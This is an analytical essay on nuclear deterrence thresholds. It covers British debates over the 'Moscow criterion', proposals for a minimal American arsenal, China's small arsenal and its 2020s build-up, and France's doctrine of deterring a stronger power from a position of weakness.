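### The Moscow criterion

British planners were closer to a weak state's position because they wanted a force that could deter the Soviet Union without American help. In *Unacceptable Damage*, Ainslie (2013) used government files to reconstruct how they decided what was enough to deter. A military study group known as JIGSAW estimated that a country would stop functioning, which it called "breakdown", if an attack affected half its population or three-quarters of its city dwellers. Its estimates of the warheads needed to cause breakdown in the Soviet Union ranged from about 100 to 17,670.

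In 1959 another official group settled on destroying 40 cities, which would require 44 one-megaton warheads to reach their targets and would kill 38 million people. Sir Robert Scott, the group's chairman, thought the number arbitrary and suggested ten cities. The Royal Air Force said ten was too few, the Treasury wanted a low figure to save money, and ministers chose 15.

These British estimates imply about 860,000 deaths per warhead, more than three times the Pentagon's average for the first hundred warheads of the same size. McNamara's staff counted only 44.7 million people in the 50 largest Soviet cities, so the British planners were assuming either that nearly everyone in their 40 cities would die or that fallout would kill many people elsewhere. British and American planners could therefore arrive at very different numbers of warheads for the same number of deaths.

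In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises British ministers, judged that losing 20 major cities would be an unacceptable blow to the Soviet Union. It also said it was reasonable to think that losing the five largest would put Soviet leaders "at an unacceptable disadvantage in relation to the United States". Officials came to call the five-city version the Moscow criterion. It depended on the Soviet Union having a rival of its own size that would gain from any damage Britain did, so a weak state could not rely on it against an adversary without such a rival.

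The two answers also fitted the submarines Britain was about to buy, since one Polaris boat on patrol could destroy five cities and two could destroy 20. Both answers are numbers of cities destroyed, so they depend on how many warheads reach their targets.

British officials changed the meaning of the Moscow criterion in 1972. The Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, and they inferred that it valued the city most, so they wanted a force that could get through those defences. From 1976 to 1982, however, Britain could guarantee the required damage to Moscow only when two submarines were available. With only one, it planned to attack five or ten undefended cities instead. *Maintaining the 'Moscow Criterion'*, by Stoddart, dates the military chiefs' recommendation to retarget Polaris to 1975–76. For much of this period, Britain relied on a threat that fell short of its own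 standard. The Soviet Union didn't attack, but there is no sign that it was looking for an opportunity to do so.

Sir Antony Duff, a Foreign Office official, reviewed the criteria in 1978 for the force that would replace Polaris. He offered ministers several choices:

- destroying command bunkers in and outside Moscow
- destroying four cities including Moscow
- sparing Moscow and causing the breakdown of ten other cities
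- sparing Moscow and landing one warhead on each of 30 targets

Duff thought any of these would be adequate, although he considered the threat to the bunkers the most certain to deter. A city counted as broken down if 40 per cent of its buildings suffered severe damage and 40 per cent of its people died. Earlier in the decade the threshold had been 50 per cent.

David Owen, the foreign secretary, proposed a much lower standard of one million dead. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, replied that this was too low by a factor of about ten. Officials were so worried about Owen's view that they persuaded the prime minister, James Callaghan, to keep Duff's report from Owen and Denis Healey, the chancellor, for six months. They feared the two men would use it to show that destroying Moscow was not essential, which would have undermined the case for Chevaline, the upgrade meant to get Polaris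 past Moscow's defences.

Ainslie, who campaigned against British nuclear weapons, concludes that the desire for a particular weapon often determined the criterion for unacceptable damage. In 1977, before Duff's study began, the Navy chose Trident to succeed Polaris. Quinlan defended the British deterrent for most of his life, yet he described its early years in much the same way, writing that planners had mostly looked at what the existing or intended force could do and then considered "whether that sufficed".

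### Proposals for a minimal American force

The proposals of 311, 500, 900 and 1,000 warheads for the United States count weapons owned or deployed, so they aren't directly comparable with McNamara's 400 or the Navy's 232. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub (2010), in *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics*, reached 311 by adding up the weapons in a force they considered sensible: 100 land-based missiles, 192 submarine missiles and 19 bombers, each counted as one weapon. They assumed a surprise attack would destroy half, leaving more than 150. But four of their eight submarines would be in port at any time, so an attack that destroyed everything except the submarines at sea would leave 96.

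Cimbala and Korb (2024) wanted limits that Washington and Moscow could both accept, and that might later include China. They examined ceilings of 1,000 and 500 deployed strategic warheads. If both countries' forces were on crisis alert, either could absorb an attack and retaliate with more than 500 warheads under the higher ceiling. Under the lower one, the United States could retaliate with more than 300 and Russia with more than 200. A surprise attack in peacetime would probably leave fewer, because bombers are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons and only some submarines are at sea.

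In 2012, the retired general James Cartwright and others drew up a plan for the disarmament group Global Zero that called for a total stockpile of 900 warheads, half of them in reserve.

Analysts disagree just as much about what to target and how to protect the weapons from attack. Robert Norris, Hans Kristensen and Ivan Oelrich proposed in 2009 that the United States aim low-yield weapons at power plants, refineries and transport centres. They would have kept bombers and land-based missiles and scrapped the submarines. *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013) proposed a smaller arsenal based entirely on submarines.

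| Criterion or proposal | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1959 | 232 targets | Arriving warheads |
| British study group, 1959 | 44 warheads on 40 cities | Arriving warheads |
| Joint Intelligence Committee, 1962 | 5 or 20 cities | Cities destroyed by arriving warheads |
| McNamara, 1964 | 400 warheads | Arriving warheads |
| Duff, 1978, lowest option | 30 targets or 10 cities | Targets hit or cities destroyed by arriving warheads |
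| Owen, 1978 | 1 million dead | Deaths caused by arriving warheads |
| Forsyth and colleagues | 311 warheads | Owned; more than 150 surviving |
| Global Zero, 2012 | 900 warheads | Owned; half deployed |
| Cimbala and Korb | 500 or 1,000 warheads | Deployed; more than 300 or 500 surviving on the American side |

### One warhead on one city

Bundy's claim that a single hydrogen bomb on a single city would restrain a president sets a far lower threshold than any of these. Forsyth and colleagues estimate that a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above Trafalgar Square on a working day would kill about 240,000 people instantly and cause 410,000 casualties. The same weapon above Mumbai would kill more than a million, so one warhead there could meet Owen's criterion. At the London rate, it would take about five to kill as many people. The 240,000 deaths in London would be about 3 per cent of the city's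 population, far short of the 40 per cent that Duff required to count a city as destroyed.

Burr thinks the Cuban missile crisis supports the lower standard. In his account, the chance that even one Soviet missile would survive was enough to deter Kennedy from an air strike, although Trachtenberg thought an invasion was still likely.

A force expected to land one warhead on average may still land none. In the invented example, where about seven of every 100 warheads arrive, a state would need to own 14 to land one on average. If each warhead arrived or failed independently, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none arrived. Landing 400 on average would take about 5,600.

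### What Soviet leaders feared

All these figures are guesses about what other people would find unacceptable. The Joint Intelligence Committee deliberately left psychological and political factors out of its ranking of Soviet cities. In a paper hosted by Brookings (2012), Keith Payne calls the American method "comforting and convenient", because it seems to give a precise answer to a question that has none. Departmental interests pushed the guesses in different directions. McNamara wanted a standard low enough to hold back the Air Force, while British officials defended one high enough to justify Chevaline.

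Soviet behaviour gives little support to the idea that Moscow used the same standards. Henry Rowen, a former Pentagon official and president of RAND, drew on interviews with Soviet veterans in his introduction to Sokolski's collection. He concluded that Soviet leaders took a long time to decide that nuclear war was unwinnable. They kept adding missiles, air defences and civil defences long after American theory implied that they should stop, and they never accepted that vulnerability was good. They may still have feared losing one city as much as Bundy thought any leader would. A government that dreads such a loss may spend heavily to avoid it, so Soviet spending on defences does not show how much damage would have deterred Moscow.

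## China's small and vulnerable arsenal, from 1964 to the recent build-up

While British and American planners were working out how many Soviet cities they would need to destroy, China faced the Soviet Union with a much weaker force. Until the early 1980s it had no missile that could reach Moscow or Washington. For part of that time it was on bad terms with both, but neither attacked it. China therefore provides the longest real test of a small and vulnerable arsenal, although both superpowers also had reasons not to attack that were unrelated to its warheads.

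### What Mao and Deng expected of a few bombs

Mao Zedong wanted the bomb mainly so that nobody could threaten China with one. In 1950, during the Korean War, he wrote that if the Americans used atomic bombs, China could only let them. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, dates the decision to build a bomb to 1955 and traces it to the nuclear threats that Chinese leaders felt they had faced in that war and in the Taiwan Strait. Mao thought a handful of weapons could do enormous damage, and in 1958 he told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. He also reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six atomic bombs nobody could bomb his cities, but that remark is third-hand, from Richard Nixon's memoirs.

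Fravel and Medeiros studied the speeches, memoirs and official chronologies of Chinese leaders for *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010). They found that leaders from Mao to Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s, held much the same view, which was that nuclear weapons were for deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear blackmail, and that a few would be enough. They found no sign that Mao or Deng Xiaoping, who led China after him, had worked out what a force would need to survive an attack, or how much damage an enemy would find unacceptable. Deng told Chile's foreign minister in 1978 that China would stop building once it had the power to counterattack. In 1983 he told the Canadian prime minister that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, they would "suffer some retaliation".

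Scholars argue most over a phrase from the memoirs of Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the bomb and missile programmes. He wrote that China needed *qima de huanji shouduan* in case of a surprise nuclear attack. Wu translates this as "the rudimentary means of counter strike" and infers that Nie wanted retaliation to be possible, not certain. Fravel and Medeiros translate *qima* as "minimum" and think Chinese leaders wanted assured retaliation. The wording is weak evidence for either view, because it is one adjective in a memoir and, as Fravel and Medeiros point out, neither Nie's collected military works nor the chronology of his life includes an official document in which he used the phrase.

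### What China had

China tested its first nuclear device on a tower on 16 October 1964. The device could not have been delivered to a target. A bomber dropped the second in May 1965. The table follows Wu's history of the force, which gives the date of deployment where Wu could establish it, and otherwise the date of a finished design or a successful test flight.

| Weapon | Date | Range | Main weakness |
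|---|---|---|---|
| H-6 bomber | 1965 | 5,760 km | Slow and easy to shoot down |
| DF-2A missile | 1966 | 1,250 km | Tied to fixed equipment; fuel could not stay in the missile |
| DF-3 missile | 1971 | 2,650 km | At first took at least four hours to prepare |
| DF-5 missile | 1981 | 12,000 km | In fixed silos; only four deployed by 1992 |
| DF-4 missile | 1983 | 4,750 km | Hard to move |
| DF-21 missile | 1985 | 1,700 km | Short range |
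| DF-31 and DF-31A missiles | 2007 | 7,200 and 11,200 km | Could not leave the roads |

Fravel and Medeiros cite estimates that China had about 75 warheads a decade after its first test and 151 in 1985, when the American and Soviet arsenals were each more than fifty times larger. China's bombers had no shelters, and its one missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol. China also had no means of detecting incoming missiles. Crews fitted the warheads at the launch site and could fire the missiles only from sites surveyed in advance. An attacker who found and destroyed those sites could have left undamaged missiles unusable.

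Poverty does not fully explain why China's arsenal stayed small. Wu calculated in 2013 that China had enough plutonium and uranium for 450 to 640 warheads, when it probably had about 240. The US Defense Intelligence Agency also expected China to build more warheads than it did. In 1984 the agency projected over 800 by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s.

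### The strike that Washington considered in 1963 and 1964

American officials seriously considered destroying China's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear plants or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The following spring Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that an attack would probably only delay the programme, that Washington might not know where all the plants were, and that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power.

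On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone, though they still wanted to sound out Moscow about joint action. McGeorge Bundy recorded the decision in a memorandum. China tested its bomb a month later.

Before 1964 China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so fear of them cannot explain why the United States did not attack. The political consequences of an unprovoked attack, the doubtful intelligence and the modest expected gain were enough to dissuade it. All three still applied after 1964, so China's later safety does not by itself show that its warheads deterred an attack.

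### The Soviet threats of 1969

In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri, a river on their border. That summer and autumn Moscow signalled that it might attack China. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Late that month American intelligence saw Soviet air force units in the Far East stop flying, which can be a way to ready every aircraft at once. On 28 August an editorial in *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, warned that a war with China would involve "lethal armament and modern means of delivery". In September Victor Louis, a journalist known to work for the KGB, hinted in a London newspaper at a nuclear attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had argued in the Politburo for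 unrestricted use of nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good.

China could have done very little in reply. By Wu's count it had two H-6 bombers and a small number of DF-2 and DF-2A missiles. An H-6 could in theory have reached Moscow on a one-way flight, but Nie had called the aircraft clumsy, slow and vulnerable to radar and missiles. The DF-2A could reach several cities in the Soviet Far East. Its crew had to fill it with liquid oxygen, using bulky equipment at a fixed site, and then launch it within hours.

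The missile force was also in chaos because of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and state. In July 1967, the military leadership appointed General Xiang Shouzhi to command the force. Political activists denounced him 43 days later, before he had learned of his appointment.

Chinese leaders behaved as if they expected an attack, and most of them left Beijing. On 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put all the armed forces on alert, including the missile troops, which Wu says had never happened before and had not happened again by 2013. Premier Zhou Enlai had told his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September that China would resist a preventive war to the end, but he had not mentioned nuclear retaliation.

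No strike came, and historians have at least four explanations. Wu thinks the prospect of a long guerrilla struggle against an invader, a "people's war", deterred Moscow. His main evidence is a 1970 conversation in which Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told Shevchenko that a large nuclear attack would mean world war and a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. Vitaly Shlykov, who supervised Soviet military intelligence estimates in the early 1970s, also recalled that Moscow did not fear China's nuclear weapons then. Both statements are recollections, and Ogarkov may have told a diplomat only part of what he thought.

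American opposition may also have mattered. Soviet officials had asked for Washington's reaction, and on 5 September Elliot Richardson, a senior State Department official, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. Alternatively, the threats may have been a bluff to get China to negotiate. If so, they worked, since border talks opened in Beijing on 20 October.

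Believers in existential deterrence can offer a fourth explanation, that Soviet leaders would not risk even a few Chinese bombs on Vladivostok or Khabarovsk. Nobody can rule this out without the Politburo's records, but Shlykov's account counts against it. The explanation is also unnecessary. On the decision rule p × D > B, the prospect of guerrilla war reduces B, the attacker's net gain, perhaps below zero. A government that expects no gain from an attack has no reason to launch one, however unlikely it thinks retaliation is.

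The crisis provides much clearer evidence about coercion. Mao had wanted the bomb so that nobody could blackmail China, but five years after the first test, Soviet threats of nuclear attack drove China's leaders out of Beijing. The Soviet enquiry in Washington was specifically about China's nuclear facilities, so the arsenal may have attracted the threat as well as failing to prevent it.

### How uncertain is enough?

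Wu treats 1969 as a case in which first-strike uncertainty was too low to deter. He adapted the American question of the 1960s, "how much is enough?", to ask "how uncertain is enough?" He reasoned that the chance of Chinese retaliation had risen from just above zero in 1964 towards certainty as the force improved. If he could find when a government began to believe in that retaliation, he could roughly estimate its threshold from the weapons China had in service at the time, though he did not try to express the threshold as a percentage.

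American assessments of China's arsenal changed between 1971 and 1974. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told the National Security Council that the United States had no ability to disarm the Soviet Union but had some ability to disarm China. In a June 1974 estimate, American intelligence credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union. The main change was the arrival of the DF-3, a mobile missile whose fuel could stay in its tanks. China had only about 25 of them, and each needed a convoy of service trucks and hours of preparation. But the Americans thought that concealment, mobility and hardening (reinforced shelters) gave the force some ability to survive. Wu leaves out hardening because he thinks it makes little difference against a much stronger attacker. He concludes that, to consider a retaliatory force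 credible, foreign governments required missiles that were mobile, hidden and able to reach valuable targets.

Chinese leaders took about ten years longer to be convinced. They knew that their missile troops could not launch without help from factory engineers or test-range staff. The troops first launched a missile on their own in March 1977, with one regiment and an old type of missile. Until the early 1980s the force was useless for half of every year, because its experienced soldiers left the army at the same time and the recruits had to learn the job. In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, soon to be defence minister, still listed nuclear weapons as one of China's two weak points. The missile force formally went on combat duty in 1984. In 1986 Zhang told colleagues that China's weapons were few and poor in quality but gave it the power to strike back.

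Wu attributes the gap to how intelligence services work. Satellites can show that a missile is in the field but rarely whether its crew can fire it, so foreign analysts assumed the crew could. Both sides then had reason to be cautious, because China knew its force was weak and its adversaries overestimated it.

The finding is useful, and the threshold is strikingly low. The DF-3 could not reach Moscow, so it would have failed the Moscow criterion that British officials were using at the time. Wu's evidence for Soviet beliefs is thin, however. He had no Soviet intelligence estimates and relied on a 1994 article in which a Russian military professor dated China's first substantial nuclear force to 1974. The American estimate was about whether China could hit the Soviet Union, not about what would deter an American president. Soviet behaviour doesn't help locate the threshold either, since Moscow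 did not attack before or after 1974. The method shows when analysts came to believe that China could carry out a second strike, but not whether any leader would have attacked without that belief.

### Four readings of the same restraint

Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, argued in 2007 that China kept few weapons because its leaders believed that deterrence was easy and depended little on the size and readiness of a force. Fravel and Medeiros object that he inferred this belief from the small size of the force. They give more weight to what China was unable to do. During the Cultural Revolution, the staff of its main military research institute fell from 1,000 to an authorised 300. Extreme secrecy prevented officers from discussing nuclear plans, and nobody could question what Mao and Deng had said. The missile force did not produce a proper study of how to use its weapons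 until the mid-1980s. On this account, China wanted assured retaliation all along but for decades lacked the organisation and expertise to pursue it.

Wu replies, in effect, that China could have moved closer to assured retaliation at any time by keeping some missiles on alert, but chose not to because its leaders cared more about keeping political control of the warheads. This is a good point about readiness, but it does less to explain the noisy submarines and slow missiles, which China was trying to improve.

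Avery Goldstein thought an attacker's doubt about success would deter a strike on China, while Keir Lieber and Daryl Press thought the United States could use its ability to disarm China to apply political pressure. These views are closer than they sound, because an American strike on 20 missiles in silos might well have succeeded and a president might still have refused to risk several cities on it. The three scholars disagree about how high a chance of success a president would demand, a threshold nobody has observed.

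China's long record with a small arsenal is weaker evidence about deterring the United States than its length suggests, because for much of the time when China was most exposed to American attack, Washington had little reason to attack it. Zhang argues that Chinese leaders built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union, and that they stopped building weapons and making nuclear material for them once the force could strike back at Soviet cities. That force could do almost nothing to the United States, which was by then nearly an ally.

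### The build-up of the 2020s

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. It has dropped an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035 and reported in 2025 that production had slowed. Since 2020 China has dug 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles in three desert fields and has been building 30 more for the older liquid-fuelled DF-5. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. They estimate that just over 300 of these launchers may have missiles assigned to them, and that those missiles can carry more than 400 warheads.

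China had relied on hiding its missiles, but satellites found its new silos within months. The silos are useful because there are so many of them. Attacking each of the 350 new silos with two warheads would take 700, about 40 per cent of the warheads the United States has deployed. An attacker would also have to target silos that may be empty. The Pentagon says that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of the desert silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. The silo fields are also beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles.

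China may also plan to launch the silo missiles on warning. It had probably put five early-warning satellites into orbit by early 2025. In a 2021 exercise, the commander of a launch battalion heard that an enemy missile would hit in five minutes and ordered his crews to fire from where they were, although reports did not specify whether the unit had a nuclear role. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, judges that China is probably adopting launch on warning while keeping its no-first-use promise.

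Reliability is still a problem. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly, and satellite images from that spring show covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs. This weakens one of Wu's assumptions. In the 1970s foreign analysts assumed China's missiles worked because they could not tell otherwise. If American intelligence can now detect faulty lids, a future attacker may not make the same assumption.

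### Had the old minimum stopped being enough?

The Chinese government says its nuclear policy has not changed. Its white paper of November 2025 repeats that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires, a level it has never defined. Zhang largely accepts this. In his account, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and decided the size of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. They kept their old standard, a reliable ability to strike back, but found that a force built to deter Moscow could not meet it against Washington. American missile defences added to the problem, because interceptors that could not stop a full Chinese attack might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

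Chinese experts had worried about this for decades, but their leaders had not acted on it. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2021) commentary, the leaders held back because China had other priorities and saw no immediate external threat. If that is right, the old minimum depended on a judgment that an attack was unlikely, as well as on a theory of what would deter one. On that account, the minimum became too small when relations with the United States soured, even before anyone had shown that the weapons were more vulnerable.

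Survivability does not explain everything China is building. Bombers and noisy submarines add little to its ability to ride out an American strike, and the new DF-5 silos hold missiles that take longer to prepare for launch. China also has roughly 100 warheads for shorter-range missiles, and the Pentagon thinks it is probably seeking some with yields below 10 kilotons. Those would be more useful in a war over Taiwan than in retaliation against American cities.

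Cheng's survey includes several explanations that fit these weapons better. Gerald Brown thinks China wants to keep outsiders from intervening if it fights a conventional war in the Taiwan Strait. David Logan and Phillip Saunders find that it wants a secure second strike and a way to answer limited nuclear attacks, and say it might later seek parity for status. Cheng doubts that parity is the goal, and even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

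The Chinese analyst Tong Zhao puts more weight on politics. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, a 2024 Carnegie Endowment report, he asks whether China still holds to its traditionally limited nuclear aims. Cheng cites his argument that Xi's increasingly closed and loyal circle has stifled the internal debate that might have slowed the expansion. More recently, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, he traced the build-up largely to a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. On that view, the larger arsenal is meant to discourage pressure short of war, which Mao's few bombs failed to do in 1969.

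Lyle Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the minimum*, calls the build-up a significant recalibration of minimum deterrence, which seems a fair description of Chinese policy. The build-up is weaker evidence about what would deter an American president. China's leaders have always set a higher standard for their force than foreign analysts did, and in the 1970s and 1980s they took ten years longer than those analysts to trust it. By 2019 they no longer trusted a force of about 290 warheads, but no American government had tested whether they were right.

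Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China can scatter its launchers through tunnels across huge mountain ranges. Wu is less sure, since an attacker could collapse the entrances and trap the missiles inside. The tunnels also protect China best when it has warning, because China still keeps most of its warheads in storage. Zhang expects the final size of the arsenal to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. Deng made a similar point in 1981, telling visitors that China would have more nuclear weapons if others did.

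## France's doctrine of deterring the strong from weakness

China's leaders never worked out how much damage their weapons had to do. French officers and politicians, who also faced the Soviet Union with a far smaller force, argued about this question for more than twenty years. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and had 36 nuclear bombers by 1966. The French called the argument that such a small force could be enough *dissuasion du faible au fort*, deterrence of the strong by the weak.

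### A threat in proportion to the prize

Pierre Gallois, an air force colonel on NATO's planning staff, became the best-known advocate of the idea. On the evening of 2 April 1956 he took about 20 kilos of secret documents to a Paris hotel and discussed nuclear strategy with Charles de Gaulle, then out of office, until two in the morning. At the end, de Gaulle said that a French force need only "tear an arm" off an aggressor. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais describes the meeting in a chapter of Sokolski's collection.

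Gallois published the full argument in 1960. He argued that a medium-sized country is worth less to an attacker than a large one, so a weaker state doesn't have to match its enemy's weapons as long as it can do more damage than its conquest would be worth. In terms of the rule p × D > B, this proportional deterrence means that B is smaller for a weaker state, so a smaller D is enough to protect it.

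Suppose Soviet leaders would have given up four of their own cities to possess France, and 40 to eliminate the United States. If they were certain of retaliation, France would have to threaten five cities to deter them, and the United States 41. If they thought the chance of retaliation was only one in four, France would have to threaten more than 16. At 5 per cent, it would have to threaten more than 80, over twice as many as 36 bombers could hit with one bomb each. On this argument, a small force is enough only if the attacker thinks retaliation is fairly likely.

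Gallois also argued that even a slight chance of such a terrible penalty would deter anyone. If so, there was little need to work out proportions.

The doctrine's weak point is its assumption that conquering a small country would bring only a small gain. Soviet control of France would probably have brought much of Western Europe with it. An attacker might also care more about eliminating a weak state's missiles than about possessing the state. French writers soon added a safety margin, and by 1964 de Gaulle spoke of risks "incommensurable" with the benefit of conquering French soil.

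Tertrais thinks Gallois gets too much credit. Admiral Raoul Castex had written in October 1945 that weak nations would have atomic weapons too, and that numbers would matter little when each weapon was so powerful. British officials had reached similar conclusions by the late 1950s, and Gallois himself called their force a model for France.

### Defence in every direction

In December 1967 General Charles Ailleret, chief of staff of the French armed forces, published an article in the *Revue de Défense Nationale* contrasting "directed" defence with defence *tous azimuts*, an artillery term meaning "in all directions". The article attracted attention partly because Ailleret wrote it. A Spanish commentary, *Un ultimo aspecto de la estrategia francesa*, ranked him third in France on defence matters, after de Gaulle and the armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer.

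Ailleret proposed that France stop preparing against one particular enemy. He wanted it to build missiles with megaton warheads and global range, and in time become a military power in space. He reasoned that new weapons would stay in service for decades, and nobody could say who would threaten France twenty years later. He also thought that more countries were likely to get the bomb and that a distant war could quickly spread.

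The article appeared soon after France left NATO's integrated military command, and a force able to strike anywhere could strike the United States. De Gaulle had said at least once in private that nuclear weapons were as useful against an "abusive protector" as against an aggressor.

De Gaulle had the idea before Ailleret. In 1959 he told military cadets that France could in theory be destroyed from any point in the world, and that its force must be able to act anywhere on earth. In a personal instruction in January 1967, he called for intercontinental forces that could strike any major power by 1980, with seven or eight missile submarines and thermonuclear warheads. Ailleret's article, which de Gaulle approved, gave a public rationale for this goal.

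France had almost none of this. Its bombers had a range of about 3,000 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow but less than half the distance to Washington. France did not test a thermonuclear device until 1968, and its first missile submarine did not begin patrols until 1972. Ailleret, who died in an air crash in March 1968, had wanted a land-based missile with a range of 8,000 kilometres, but the government decided that it could not afford one, especially after the strikes and unrest that May.

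France's actual targets were always Soviet. De Gaulle's instructions of December 1961 were about damage to the Soviet Union, and in private he named Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and Odessa. In 1969 the new chief of staff, General Michel Fourquet, spoke publicly about fighting Soviet armies in close coordination with France's allies. Later governments still invoked the slogan *tous azimuts* ("all directions"), and in 1977 France claimed that its submarine missiles could reach targets anywhere in the world. This was true, but only because a submarine can sail closer to its target. The slogan was official policy only briefly, and France's actual plans for using its force never followed it.

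### From cities to centres of power

French leaders measured the damage they wanted in several ways. In 1961 de Gaulle spoke of being able to destroy 20 Russian cities by 1962, although the first bombers did not enter service until 1964. His instructions that December were to cut the Soviet Union's "economic function" by about half. In January 1963 he told ministers that the force would make it possible "to kill as many Russians as there are French".

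Analysts call this last standard equivalence. It was easy to explain, but it departs from Gallois's idea because the number of French people, which measures what France stood to lose, is a poor guide to what Moscow stood to gain.

French planners, like British ones, set the standard to suit the weapons they had. Messmer said in 1963 that targeting cities was the only sensible option with the means France had. France had few warheads, poor intelligence and missiles too inaccurate for much else. Before the force was operational, Ailleret argued that a few cleverly placed nuclear strikes would terrify an enemy. The American magazine Time called his strategy "custom-made to fit the force itself".

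The force grew quickly in the 1970s, mostly because France replaced its early warheads with much larger ones:

| Year | Weapons | Warheads available, at most | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 36 bombers | 36 | 2 megatons |
| 1974 | Bombers, 18 missiles in silos, two or three submarines | 86 | 21 megatons |
| 1981 | Bombers, 18 missiles in silos, four or five submarines | 118 | 84 megatons |

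Colonel Lucien Poirier, who worked on the doctrine at the defence ministry, estimated that by 1970 France could kill 14 to 18 million Soviet citizens with a 50 per cent chance of success. For 1981, Tertrais uses a more optimistic American calculation that it would take about 85 one-megaton warheads to attack the 50 largest cities in the western Soviet Union, which had 46 million inhabitants. France then had 82 such warheads and 36 smaller bombs, so Tertrais concludes that it had reached equivalence.

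That conclusion is based on the warheads France could have used before any losses. A surprise attack on the silos, airfields and port would have left at most three submarines at sea, carrying 48 warheads in total. These would not have been enough even for the 30 largest western Soviet cities, which needed about 60, and some missiles would have failed or faced the defences around Moscow. France probably did not meet its own standard for a second strike in 1981. But by the same calculation, 31 warheads would have been enough for the ten largest Soviet cities, with 21 million people, and few leaders would have thought that loss tolerable.

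In the late 1970s the government began to describe its targets differently. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, president from 1974 to 1981, later said he had asked for the destruction of 40 per cent of Soviet economic capacity west of the Urals and the disruption of the country's leadership, and had refused to set a percentage of the Soviet population as the goal. Officials gave several reasons for the change: Soviet civil defences might protect people, some important industries lay far from any large city, and Soviet leaders might not care enough about their population.

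Tertrais found little evidence of how far the war plans changed, and Giscard went back to talking about population after he left office. More recent presidents have preferred the phrase "centres of power". In a February 2020 speech, Emmanuel Macron defined these as an enemy's political, economic and military nerve centres. Many of them are in big cities, so strikes on them might kill more people than the new wording suggests.

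### A single warning

France's threat to destroy Soviet cities was hard to believe unless the Soviets attacked French cities first. Carrying it out in response to Soviet tanks crossing West Germany would have started a nuclear exchange that France could not survive. Even in private, de Gaulle avoided promising to treat a conventional attack like a nuclear one. By 1964 he was considering a nuclear "warning shot", and France later developed short-range weapons that could deliver it.

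The generals disagreed about what these weapons were for. Poirier wanted them to send a political signal. French forces would test the enemy's intentions by making it commit more troops, and then fire once to show that the next strike would fall on the enemy's homeland. Fourquet wanted the weapons to do as much damage as possible to the advancing army. For some years ministers endorsed both purposes. By 1977 the prime minister, Raymond Barre, was stressing the political purpose, and called the single strike a last and solemn warning "before the Apocalypse".

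Giving only one warning makes sense for the weaker side because the stronger power can sustain a series of limited strikes for longer, and each round would use up weapons that France might need for its final threat. NATO's plans allowed for more strikes after the first, but French officials rejected this approach. A single warning shot is also a version of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance."

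The warning could also provoke the disarming strike it is meant to prevent. A dominant power that has just suffered one nuclear explosion, and has been told that the next will hit its cities, has a strong reason to destroy the remaining weapons at once. France could take that risk after 1972 because it had submarines at sea, but the risk would be much greater for a state that had only truck-mounted and silo-based missiles.

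France has kept the option of a single, limited nuclear strike. *More warheads, less transparency* (Barone, 2026) reports that Macron confirmed this in a speech in March 2026.

### Why would Paris invite its own destruction?

Raymond Aron, the political scientist who became the doctrine's leading French critic, thought the French force was vulnerable and could not do enough damage to be credible. He had been a close friend of Gallois, but came to call him the "world champion of dogmatism" and his theories a "logical delirium". Aron saw a French bomb as insurance against an unpredictable future and as a way to make the Americans share technology and discuss strategy seriously, but he disputed the claim that France could use it to hold off the Soviet Union alone.

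De Gaulle argued that "a man and a country can only die but once". Once France could mortally wound an aggressor, and the aggressor believed it would, extra megatons made no difference. Gallois added that a democracy could make such a threat only for an absolutely vital cause, so it could credibly defend only its own survival this way. He wanted retaliation to be automatic. Until 1981, however, the president was reportedly the only person who held the authorisation codes, so France's resolve depended on one man's character. De Gaulle had done much to convince people of his own resolve.

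Some French strategists also thought that Moscow might not respond by destroying France, since "one does not destroy the prize". But an attacker who wanted France intact would also spare its cities, and retaliating would then be the suicide that McNamara had warned of. France could also survive conquest, as it had recovered from the German occupation of 1940 to 1944. De Gaulle was determined to prevent another occupation, but his successors might have preferred one to the loss of every French city.

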